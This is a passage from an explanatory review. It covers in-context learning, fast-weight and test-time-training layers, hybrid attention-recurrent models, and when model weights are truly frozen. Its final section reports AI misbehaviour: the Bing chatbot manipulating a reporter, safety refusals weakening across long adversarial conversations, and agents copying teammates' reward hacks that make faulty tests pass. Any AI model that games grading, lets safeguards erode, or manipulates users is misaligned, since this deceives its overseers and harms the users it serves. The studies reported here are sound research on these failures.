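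Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the context. They concluded that the models were doing reinforcement learning. Their method did not do best on every task; on problems from a mathematics competition, one version of Qwen3-32B solved 80% with rewards and 83% with self-criticism.

In another test, a model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the attempt. Scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while scores from independent attempts and written self-reflection soon levelled off.

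To test the role of the rewards, Kwon and colleagues had Qwen-3.5-9B build up a record of its attempts in separate runs with true, reversed, random or no rewards. The tasks were two sets of programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The model did better with any of these records than without one, and its performance was similar across all four conditions. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with reversed rewards than with true ones. By contrast, the 2016 bandit agents trained without rewards performed no better than chance.

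In a second experiment, six models received the same five attempts with different rewards. Of the 360 combinations of model and programming problem, 213 showed no improvement over answering without a record. In 133, the model improved but did at least as well with random or reversed rewards as with true ones. True rewards gave the best result in only 14. The 133 include ties, so some may be easy problems that the model solved equally well whatever the rewards.

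Kwon and colleagues then measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced a program from its context. The table gives the share of new answers that matched the worst or the best of ten earlier attempts:

| Contents of the context | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
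| The same, but with this attempt's reward reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, with this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

The rewards changed copying in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict, but showing the model a bad attempt still made it more likely to repeat that attempt, even when the reward was low. Telling the model to try something different barely reduced copying. When failures recur in the context, the model can therefore keep repeating them.

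Kwon and colleagues call the effect of reward small, about 14% of the effect of showing an attempt. That figure is based on the probability of copying the worst attempt. For the best attempt, adding true rewards raised the probability of copying by 1.2 percentage points, more than the 0.7 points from showing the attempt without rewards.

The accuracy of the attempts also mattered surprisingly little. Programs with their lines shuffled, or with an error that stopped them running, helped about as much as the originals. Using attempts at a different problem halved the average programming score, from 0.245 to 0.122, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that attempts must be relevant to the task. The ScienceWorld evidence for this is weak, because the average score was −43.0 with attempts at a different task and −42.2 with the model's own accumulated attempts.

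The two groups' results conflict most directly on ScienceWorld, where removing rewards hurt performance in Song and colleagues' experiment but not in Kwon and colleagues'. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, included as much of the history as would fit, and reported the best score reached so far. Kwon and colleagues used a smaller model, showed it at most ten randomly chosen attempts, and reported the score of each new attempt. Any of these differences could help explain the conflict. Kwon and colleagues also did not test models with more than 100 billion weights.

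The kind of task may also explain part of the disagreement. A model that can already write a suitable program may need only a reminder of what an attempt looks like, but for an abstract it has never read, the reward is its main source of information about the right wording. Kwon and colleagues similarly suggest that this method works mainly where the model could already produce a good answer.

### Does a model need a state if it has the history?

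The 2020 debate about inner learning also covered recurrence. Botvinick's group had listed memory as a condition for inner learning, but GPT-3 had no recurrent state and worked from the text alone. One commenter argued that the lack of a recurrent state made no real difference. A recurrent state is a function of the history, usually one that loses information, so a large enough network with the full history can compute anything the state could contain. It computes this through its layers, while a recurrent network does so over successive time steps. The two may still differ in speed and in the number of layers they need.

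Another commenter objected that this is true only with unlimited computation, and described a game. In a simplified version, a player announces the product of two large secret prime numbers and must reveal the primes one turn later. A recurrent network can pick the primes at random, keep them in its state and reveal them when asked. A model that has only the visible text would have to factor the product, which is believed to be extremely hard.

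The objector soon accepted that the model can get round this if its input includes random digits. It can use them to choose the primes, then calculate the same primes again later. A current model could also write the primes in its private reasoning, if the software keeps that reasoning in the model's context.

A third comment was that GPT-3 had no control over its history, whereas a recurrent network controls what its state retains. This difference has since narrowed. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes models that edit their own context and can learn to edit it better through reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model simply for removing text risks teaching it to delete important information.

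*MEMENTO* (2026) trains agents to write notes that carry over from one context window to the next. The reward for the final answer also counts towards the notes written in earlier windows, much as the bandit agents' training credited an exploratory pull with the rewards that followed.

### The limit on a fixed-size state

A state of d numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(db) different values. If more histories than that are possible, at least two must lead to the same state, and the network will respond identically to both from then on.

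Whether this matters depends on the task. The coin counter can forecast all 20 tosses from its two counts, which fit in 8 bits, while storing the exact order of the tosses would take 20 bits. A summary like this isn't enough for exact recall of arbitrary text, because any detail might be needed later.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, used this to derive a limit on copying. If a network with S possible states must repeat a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, its chance of copying the whole string is at most S/D^L. A network whose state is one bit too small succeeds at most half the time, and one whose state is ten bits too small succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. They calculate that a state made of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

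A transformer's stored keys and values grow with the text, so the same limit doesn't apply while the text fits in its context. Jelassi and colleagues showed that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by finding the earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and outputting the token that came next. This method can fail if the same few tokens occur in two places.

They then trained transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, a newer type of network with a fixed-size state, to copy random strings of letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state network, and the LSTM didn't learn the task at all. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, all the networks learned to copy them. As the test strings grew beyond that length, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers'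 accuracy declined more gradually.

The capacity limit alone is unlikely to explain these failures. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so 300 letters need only about 1,410 bits, which fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits each. The fixed-state networks probably had enough room but didn't learn a rule for using it that worked on longer sequences.

Jelassi and colleagues also tested whether pretrained models could find a number in a phone book placed in their context. Transformers from the Pythia family did far better than Mamba models of similar size, although the Mamba models predicted ordinary text better. Predicting ordinary text seldom requires copying an arbitrary earlier detail exactly, so a model can score well on average despite poor recall.

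### Hybrid models

Several recent language models combine the two kinds of memory. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a hybrid outperformed full attention on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 uses the same kind of recurrent layer. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, three of every four attention layers have a fixed-size memory that changes with each new token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* list full attention in every fourth layer up to layer 92 and in layer 93.

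The saving comes from replacing a growing cache with a fixed table of numbers, which the model updates by a rule resembling a learning algorithm. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer explains that each head's table is a 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers. If a standard attention head stored a key and a value of 128 numbers each for each token, its cache would reach that size after 64 tokens. After a million tokens, the cache would be more than 15,000 times as large as the table.

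Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the two memories separately in small versions of Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They let each model read a text, then deleted either its attention cache or its recurrent state before asking a question.

| Task | Only the attention cache kept | Only the recurrent state kept |
|---|---|---|
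| Look up an item from a short dictionary or list | 64–98% of normal accuracy | 0% |
| Answer in the language requested earlier | About 1% accuracy | 70–80% accuracy |

A model that had read "Answer only in French" did so when it had only the recurrent state. When it had only the cache, it answered in English, though it could say that the requested language was French. The recurrent state also held a rough impression of the text's content. After reading a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream" but not "sleep", models with only the recurrent state often reported that "sleep" had been on it. They made the same mistake with "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight".

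Deleting one memory leaves the model in a condition that never occurred in training, which might explain some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first text, in the language specified in the second. This is much stronger evidence that the two memories have different roles, at least in these two small models.

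Models with only a recurrent state can manage some recall, and the dictionaries and lists were short, so the zero score for lookup doesn't show that recurrent states can't store facts. A hybrid probably learns during training to leave exact lookup to attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) adds that the recurrent layers help form the query, so they influence what the attention layers look up.

Resetting a hybrid model has to clear both the attention cache and the recurrent state, because an earlier instruction can still affect the model's behaviour through the recurrent state after the cache is gone.

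## Network layers whose memory is trained while the model runs

The recurrent layers of Kimi K3 keep their state in square tables of numbers. An ordinary layer of weights is also a table of numbers, used to turn one list of numbers into another. The state can therefore act as a small network inside the larger one, and the model can train this small network while reading a text.

### Fast weights

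The networks of the early 1990s that stored a former weight as a circulating signal needed many extra neurons. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more compact arrangement in 1991 and 1992. As Irie and Gershman describe it, an optimiser trains the weights of a slow network, and these weights then stay fixed. For every input, the slow network computes changes to the weights of a second network. The second network's weights are called fast weights because they can change at every step. Some researchers had combined fast and slow weights in the 1980s, but no network in their designs learned how to change the fast weights.

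A fast network with 128 inputs and 128 outputs has 16,384 weights, too many to generate one by one. The slow network instead produces two lists of 128 numbers, now known as the key k and the value v, and multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other:

S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T

S is the table of fast weights, and the raised T turns the key from a column into a row, so the product is a table. The network looks something up by multiplying S by a query q.

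Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step, does the same thing. Its sum over the stored tokens can be regrouped:

Σ v_i (k_i^T q) = (Σ v_i k_i^T) q

The bracket on the right is S, so a model can add each token to the table and discard that token's key and value. The model loses some precision without softmax, which lets a transformer pick one entry sharply from many similar ones.

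### The delta rule

Simple addition has a flaw. If a text contains the same pair twice, the answer doubles. With single numbers, a key of 1 and a value of 2, S goes from 0 to 2 to 4. Schlag and colleagues therefore used a rule that first checks what the memory already returns for the key. The error of that answer is

E(S) = ½‖S k_t − v_t‖²

and its gradient with respect to S is (S k_t − v_t) k_t^T. One step of size β in the opposite direction gives the delta rule:

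S_t = S_{t-1} + β(v_t − S_{t-1} k_t) k_t^T

With k = 1, v = 2 and β = 0.5, the same pair has less effect each time it appears:

| Step | Answer before the update | Error | New S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

The slow weights compute the memory's training example (k, v) and step size β from each token. The outer training, which sets the slow weights, therefore determines what the memory stores and how strongly, whereas in ordinary training programmers choose the examples and the step size.

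Overlapping keys interfere with each other. Suppose S is the row (2, 0), so the key (1, 0) returns 2. The key (0.6, 0.8) then returns 1.2, although no value has been stored under it. If its correct value is 0, one update with β = 1 changes S to (1.28, −0.96). The second key now returns 0, but the first returns 1.28 instead of 2.

Later versions also shrink the old table slightly before each update, much as an LSTM's forget gate shrinks its cell. Irie and Gershman report that the delta rule consistently beats simple addition on tasks from language modelling to games. Shrinking the table helps with language modelling, but it hurt performance in some games in their unpublished experiments.

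### Test-time training layers

A table can represent only straight-line relationships between keys and values. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, allow the state to be any small network and the update to be any training step. They call the result a test-time training (TTT) layer, and built one version with a table (TTT-Linear) and one with a two-layer network (TTT-MLP). For each token, the layer does the following:

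1. The slow weights turn the token into a key, a value and a query.
2. The small network tries to predict the value from the key.
3. A gradient step changes the small network's weights to reduce the squared error.
4. The updated network processes the query, and the result is the layer's output.

Predicting one version of a token from another is not useful in itself, but during training the optimiser adjusts the slow weights so that training the small network on this task helps the whole model predict the next token. The optimiser also sets the small network's starting weights, which are the same for every text, and a rule that gives each token its own learning rate. The layer has no separate mechanism for forgetting, so an old association lasts until later updates displace it.

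Each update depends on the one before, so modern chips can't use their ability to do many calculations at once. Sun and colleagues therefore process tokens in groups of 16 and compute all the gradients in a group from the weights at the end of the previous group. Larger groups are less accurate. If one group covered the whole text, every gradient would be computed from the starting weights, and the example above would go 0, 1, 2, 3, overshooting the correct value. The updates would again simply be added together, and Sun and colleagues prove that a table trained this way from zero is equivalent to linear attention.

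The group size had a large effect on perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely choices. In a model with 125 million weights, splitting a single group of 2,048 tokens into groups of 16 reduced perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any change tested.

They compared TTT models of up to 1.3 billion weights with a transformer and Mamba. On texts of about 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the transformer performed similarly for the same amount of computation. At 8,000 tokens, both TTT versions beat Mamba. On books, the predictions of the TTT models and the transformer kept improving with more context up to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba's stopped improving after 16,000. TTT-MLP made better use of long texts than TTT-Linear, but moving its larger state in and out of memory made it slow.

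### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, train a similar small network but change how fast it learns and what it forgets. They treat the gradient as a measure of surprise, since a token that the memory already predicts well produces a small one. They also add momentum, which carries part of each update over to the following tokens:

u_t = η_t u_{t-1} − θ_t × gradient

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t-1} + u_t

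M is the memory's weights and u is the update. The model computes the step size θ, the momentum η and the forgetting α from the input. In the example with a value of 2, suppose each new step corrects half the error, η is 0.5 and α is 0. The memory goes from 0 to 1, 2 and then 2.5, because momentum still moves it at the third token even though the error has reached zero.

Behrouz and colleagues want this carry-over because the details that follow a surprising event may matter even if they are not themselves surprising. The model can set η near 0 when the subject changes, and α near 1 to clear the memory.

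Titans combines this memory with attention over a limited stretch of text. In one test, models trained on texts of 4,000 tokens had to find a number hidden in irrelevant text:

| Model | Accuracy at 2,000 tokens | Accuracy at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 98.4% | 0% |
| DeltaNet (delta rule) | 47.2% | 5.4% |
| TTT | 60.2% | 4.4% |
| Titans memory without attention | 100% | 80.2% |
| Titans memory supplying context to attention | 99.6% | 97.4% |

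Forgetting contributed to such results. Without it, the memory's accuracy in a long-text test fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

The gains on ordinary language tests are less convincing. With 760 million weights, the memory alone averaged 51.5% on eight sets of questions, compared with 48.6% for a transformer. But *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that Behrouz and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model, which may favour some designs over others. It also reports that a transformer whose attention covers only four tokens at a time does nearly as well as a full one on many popular tests, including six of those eight, so such tests reveal little about memory.

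Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) independently rebuilt Titans in *Titans Revisited*, guessing several details because no official code was available. Their version did not always beat established models, mainly because it cut the input into short chunks. In film recommendation, it scored 0.437 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.342 without the memory and 0.445 for an established model that read the whole history at once. The memory made up for most of the loss from chunking. These tests used sequences of at most 512 items, so they are weak evidence of how Titans performs on the long texts for which it was designed.

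### MesaNet

A gradient step only moves the memory towards a better answer. MesaNet instead computes the table that best fits all the pairs so far. It can do this without storing the pairs, because two running totals are enough:

G_t = γ_t G_{t-1} + β_t v_t k_t^T

H_t = γ_t H_{t-1} + β_t k_t k_t^T

The first total, G, records which values go with which keys, and the second, H, records how the keys overlap. The layer's output is G(H + Λ)^{-1}q, where Λ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. If Λ is negligible, a single example with key 1 and value 2 gives G = 2 and H = 1, so the memory immediately returns 2 for key 1. In the example with overlapping keys, MesaNet would find the row (2, −1.5), which returns the correct value for both keys.

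The factor γ controls forgetting. Suppose β is 1 and the key 1 is paired with the value 2 three times, then with the value 4. If γ is 1, all four examples count equally and the memory returns the average value, 2.5. If γ is 0.5, the memory returns 3.07 because older examples count for less.

| Design | What the update tries to reduce | How far it goes | How it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layer | Error on the current tokens | One gradient step | Later updates displace old information |
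| Titans | Error on the current tokens | One gradient step plus momentum | The memory's weights shrink by a variable amount |
| MesaNet | Total error on all tokens so far | To the best fit | Older tokens count for less |

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with a billion weights that differed only in the layer that handles memory, and tuned the learning rate separately for each:

| Test | Transformer | MesaNet | Gated DeltaNet |
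|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information in a passage | 52.3% | 41.8% | 39.5% |
| Questions that depend on longer text | 45.5% | 45.0% | 44.8% |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 7.0% | 10.1% | 8.9% |

Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with forgetting. MesaNet matched the transformer's average perplexity, but predicted early tokens better and later tokens worse. The transformer was clearly better at finding information in the context, which is consistent with the known limit on how much a fixed-size state can store.

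MesaNet needs more computation to run because it finds the best fit by repeated approximation, with 30 rounds in the main tests. Stopping once the answer was accurate enough reduced this to about nine rounds on average without hurting performance.

### New training targets and wider use

Recent work has changed what the memory learns to predict. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) starts with a deliberately simple example, a transformer without attention, which can respond only to the latest token. The model gains a memory if it takes a gradient step on its next-token prediction error after every token. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) instead trains fast weights to predict the network's internal activity at the next position. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve the long-text memory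 of models that already have fast weights.

By 2026 very large models also used the delta rule. Kimi K3's recurrent layers use a refined version of it, so the model makes many small corrections to its fast weights during each long working session. K3's test results don't isolate the effect of these layers, so the comparison in *Kimi Linear* is better evidence that they help.

### Networks that modify themselves

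In all these designs, fixed slow weights control the changes to the fast ones. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) replaces both with a single table. Training sets only the table's starting values. While the model runs, the table computes its own keys, values and learning rates and uses them to update itself with the delta rule, so each change also affects how it makes the next one.

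Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, built an agent on a similar principle. Like the 2016 bandit agents, it receives its previous action and reward at each step, but before acting it repeatedly reads from and writes to its own weights. It could learn from a single example in a version of Harlow's picture task.

The agent carries only these weights from one step to the next. To make it forget which picture was right, someone would have to reset the weights to their starting values, because clearing its neural activity would leave them unchanged.

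### Which weights are frozen?

If a model contains a memory like that of Titans, a company's statement that the model's weights are frozen is true only of the slow weights. A conversation does not change the model file, but the memory is itself a network, and the model trains its weights, the fast weights, by gradient descent throughout the conversation. The software normally discards the fast weights when the conversation ends, and the next conversation begins from the same starting values.

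The claim that a model's weights stay frozen while it runs is harder to defend for In-Place TTT, a 2026 method that *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* describes. It updates some of the transformer's existing weight matrices, which are normally frozen, as the model reads, and adds no separate memory. During a run, those weights therefore differ from the copy saved on disk.

Whether the changes last depends on the surrounding software. An operator could save the fast weights at the end of the day and load them the next morning, and the model would then carry information from one day to the next even though its file had never changed. An outside observer therefore can't rule out lasting adaptation just by comparing model files, but also has to know whether the software saves the fast weights.

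### Writing experience into a model permanently

Other methods deliberately change the slow weights so that a model can still use its experience after the context has gone. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, do this in three stages:

1. A language model attempts a task several times, with the record of its earlier attempts in its context.
2. A copy of the model, the teacher, goes back through the record with a condensed version of the experience in its context. At each point, it writes down what it would do next.
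3. Another copy, the student, trains to produce the same actions without access to that experience.

They tested this on 749 programming tasks and six text adventure games:

| Condition | Programming tasks solved | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Experience in the context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Trained directly on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Trained on the teacher's actions | 51.4% | 43.8 |

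The student kept 65% of the improvement on the programming tasks and 93% in the games. Training directly on the record achieved almost nothing, probably because this also teaches the model to repeat its mistakes. On the programming tasks, conventional reinforcement learning reached only 17.7% with almost ten times as many attempts.

These scores were measured on the same tasks that supplied the experience, and the programming records included successful solutions. The scores are therefore good evidence that the weights can retain experience, but weaker evidence that the student became a better programmer.

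Repeatedly updating a memory network doesn't guarantee lasting improvement. Di Nepi and colleagues froze the rest of their Titans model and trained only its memory for 50 passes through a set of news articles. Performance barely changed, and further passes slowly made it worse. They suspect the memory drifted away from the keys and values that the frozen part was still producing.

Interference is a more serious problem when updates are permanent. In the example with two overlapping keys, correcting one answer damaged the other. A reset repairs such damage in a fast memory, but in the slow weights it remains until someone restores an older copy or trains the model again. Developers therefore have to retest abilities unrelated to the new experience.

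Safeguards need retesting too, because a changed model may respond differently to the same instructions. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *COEVO* that the attention a model paid to different parts of its prompt shifted substantially during training. After every five training steps, they therefore freeze the model, test revised prompts on it and accept one only if performance stays within a set tolerance. This checks the new prompt, but the preceding weight updates would need separate tests.

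Both groups worked with models in training and controlled the tasks and scoring. Their results show that lasting updates from experience were technically possible by late 2026, but not that a model can safely keep updating itself while it serves customers. In that setting, nobody has checked the experience the model learns from, and each update may need a new round of tests.

### A state update under another name

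Test-time training arguably involves no training in the usual sense. The two equations for a recurrent network, one for the output and one for the next state, describe all the fast-weight layers above if the state s is a table or a small network. The slow weights stay fixed, and a fixed rule updates the state. Sun and colleagues themselves write that, with respect to the outer training, the small network's weights are "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". Kirsch and Schmidhuber similarly describe their network of tiny LSTMs as "blurring the distinction between a weight and an activation".

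The mathematics supports this objection. Linear attention is equivalent to one form of test-time training, yet few people would say that a model with linear attention trains itself on every text it processes. Sun and colleagues also prove that ordinary softmax attention fits their general definition of a TTT layer, as a learner that stores its examples and compares new inputs with them. If that counts as training, every transformer trains whenever it runs, and the word no longer distinguishes these designs from ordinary transformers.

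Treating memory updates as training is still useful for designing these layers. Sun and colleagues say that two of their most effective changes, including the small groups of tokens, would have been hard to find without this view. Momentum, forgetting and MesaNet's exact solution also come from well-known methods of training and statistics.

Wording matters more when people make promises or rules about a system. Customers told that a model "trains on your conversation" may expect the information to last, although a test-time training (TTT) layer normally loses it at the reset. They may also take "the weights are frozen" to mean that nothing lasts, even though the operator could be saving the fast weights every night. A rule that required new safety tests after any "training" could apply to every sentence a TTT model processes. Limiting the rule to changes in the model file would leave out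 the saved fast weights.

The word "optimiser" causes similar confusion. In 2020, researchers couldn't tell whether recurrent agents contained an inner optimisation process. MesaNet does contain one, because its designers built it in, and von Oswald and colleagues relate it to mesa-optimization. This process optimises the fit between keys and values in the current text, which is a much narrower objective than the goals about the outside world that worried Hubinger and his co-authors. The presence of the process is no evidence that the model as a whole has such goals.

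## Systems that picked up bad habits in use

A change of state can make a system behave worse, whether or not the change counts as training. The cause may be something the system read or observed during the episode, a tendency in its weights from training, or both.

### An agent that followed the wrong guide

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes an agent trained to learn from a companion within a single episode. The agent moves around a simulated 3D landscape and must visit coloured spheres in a repeating order, which changes from episode to episode. It gains 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. With five spheres there are 24 possible circuits. Two of them are correct, because the order also counts in reverse, so a random circuit has a 1 in 12 chance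 of being right.

In training, a scripted guide that knew the order was often present for part of the episode and then disappeared. The agent's network was an LSTM with 512 units. Like the bandit agents of 2016, it received its past reward as an input. With its weights fixed, the agent could follow the guide, keep the route in the network's state and repeat it alone. In 1,000 test trials, every correct circuit ran in the direction the guide had shown, although the reverse direction would have earned the same reward.

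The researchers then tried a guide that took a wrong route. The agent followed it and kept repeating the wrong route after the guide had gone. When a guide began correctly and switched to a wrong route halfway through, the agent still followed it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested the same agent with different companions, using five spheres and 100 random set-ups with each companion. With a correct guide, the agent scored about as well as the guide. With an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next, it repeatedly incurred penalties and scored far below a random policy. Doing nothing or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1, so the agent did worse because it was good at following.

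The rewards in training had been correct. The agent earned points only for its own visits to the right spheres, never for staying close to the guide, although a separate training target pushed its network to track the guide's position. But the guides in training were nearly perfect, so "visit the spheres in the right order" and "copy the guide" produced almost the same behaviour and rewards. Training therefore did little to favour the first rule over the second. Shah and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. They define a goal as a task that the system performs well, whether or not the network represents it internally.

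The agent kept following its guide even though it could observe the penalties. The Bayesian account suggests that it did so because it had trained only with good guides, and so never had to learn when to stop following one. Suppose that a good guide leads to a wrong sphere 5% of the time and a bad guide always does. If 1 in 100 training guides is bad, the probability that the current guide is bad rises from 1% to 17% after one penalty, 80% after two and 99% after three. If none of the training guides is bad, the probability stays at zero however many penalties follow.

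Such a network can learn to use its rewards. In an easier version of the task, with four spheres in a small, flat world, longer training produced an agent that found the order by trial and error and no longer needed a guide. In the main experiment, the training program made the worlds harder as the agent improved, which kept it dependent on the guide.

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a wider range of guides, including unreliable ones. Shah and colleagues tested a similar remedy on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. The agent had learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make it look for coins throughout. But it is hard to know in advance which features of the training tasks to vary.

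In the guide experiment, the wrong route was in the agent's state and the tendency to follow was in its weights, so a reset would remove only the route. An unwanted habit can also come from the context. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the example asked for their values before answering. When Gopher received "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but every example contained a question.

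### Chat assistants in long conversations

Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed unwanted behaviour soon after its public preview began in February 2023. *Bing Unbound*, a news roundup, describes a conversation in which the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife didn't love each other. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post of 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model", and that the context had to be cleared after each session for the same reason. Microsoft also said that most users found their answer within five turns, and it soon raised the session limit to six. The post gives no error rates for short and long sessions, so it shows what Microsoft thought the cause was but not how much session length mattered.

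OpenAI described a similar problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). It wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A conversation doesn't change an ordinary transformer's weights, so the weakening must come from how the model responds to a longer context.

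Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured such a decline in three models with downloadable weights. Each model answered a harmful request, and a second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for the information. One request was for specialist medical advice and the other was about building weapons. The table gives the share of replies that an automatic classifier judged safe:

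| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The simulated user's messages generally became less harmful later in the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions in the context made further ones more likely. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that language models tend to repeat bad attempts from their context. But a harmless-looking message, such as a request for more detail, can still pursue a harmful aim, and nobody checked the classifier's judgements by hand. The test also used only two requests and a user who never gave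 up, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

OpenAI's own later tests suggest that its models improved. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), it reported that further updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. These gains came partly from retraining, which changed how the models respond to a long history.

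Long contexts can also change a model's manner when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, copied the context at different points in real coding sessions and asked an unrelated question in each copy, such as which programming language the model liked best. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length. A model that said it had no preferences after the meaningless text might answer "Python" after the coding session.

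On one session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models moved away from their usual assistant style by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Across all 57 sessions in the study, the shift was present at the first measurement and did not grow. Shuffled text and text from unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, so the models were probably reacting to the type of text rather than learning from the particular session. The size of the shift is uncertain because the AI judges that scored the answers disagreed even about its average direction. In a September 2026 update, Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly at all.

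*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) reports that in eight-turn programming conversations, six models lost some previously correct behaviour in 40% to 73% of tasks. For five of the models, the largest losses came at the second or third turn. The requests changed at each turn, so the experiment measures the difficulty of revising a program as well as the effect of a longer conversation.

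Models don't always drift towards worse behaviour. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models instructed to be sarcastic became less hostile over 100 turns, and models instructed to be cold became warmer. Both moved back towards their default manner.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises one proposed explanation, that the opening instructions receive a smaller share of attention as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token instruction would get 10% of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 100,000. Trained models don't spread their attention evenly, so the real decline may be much smaller. A declining share could explain why a model follows an instruction to be sarcastic less closely as the text grows. It is a less convincing explanation for why safety habits stored in the weights weaken, because those habits don't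 depend on one passage of the context.

### Agents that copied a cheat

When agents work in teams, one agent's output can enter another's context. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, spreads this way. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions before starting it. About 80% of the agents used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna.

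Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required for that input.

In the team experiments, an agent could open a file containing the code that its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Most versions of the file labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected", and some agents could also read a team chat. All the models had fixed weights, so any influence had to come through the context. These results are for gpt-5.6-luna, from several experiments with slightly different instructions:

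| What the agent could read | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat | 64% |
| An unlabelled cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 21% |

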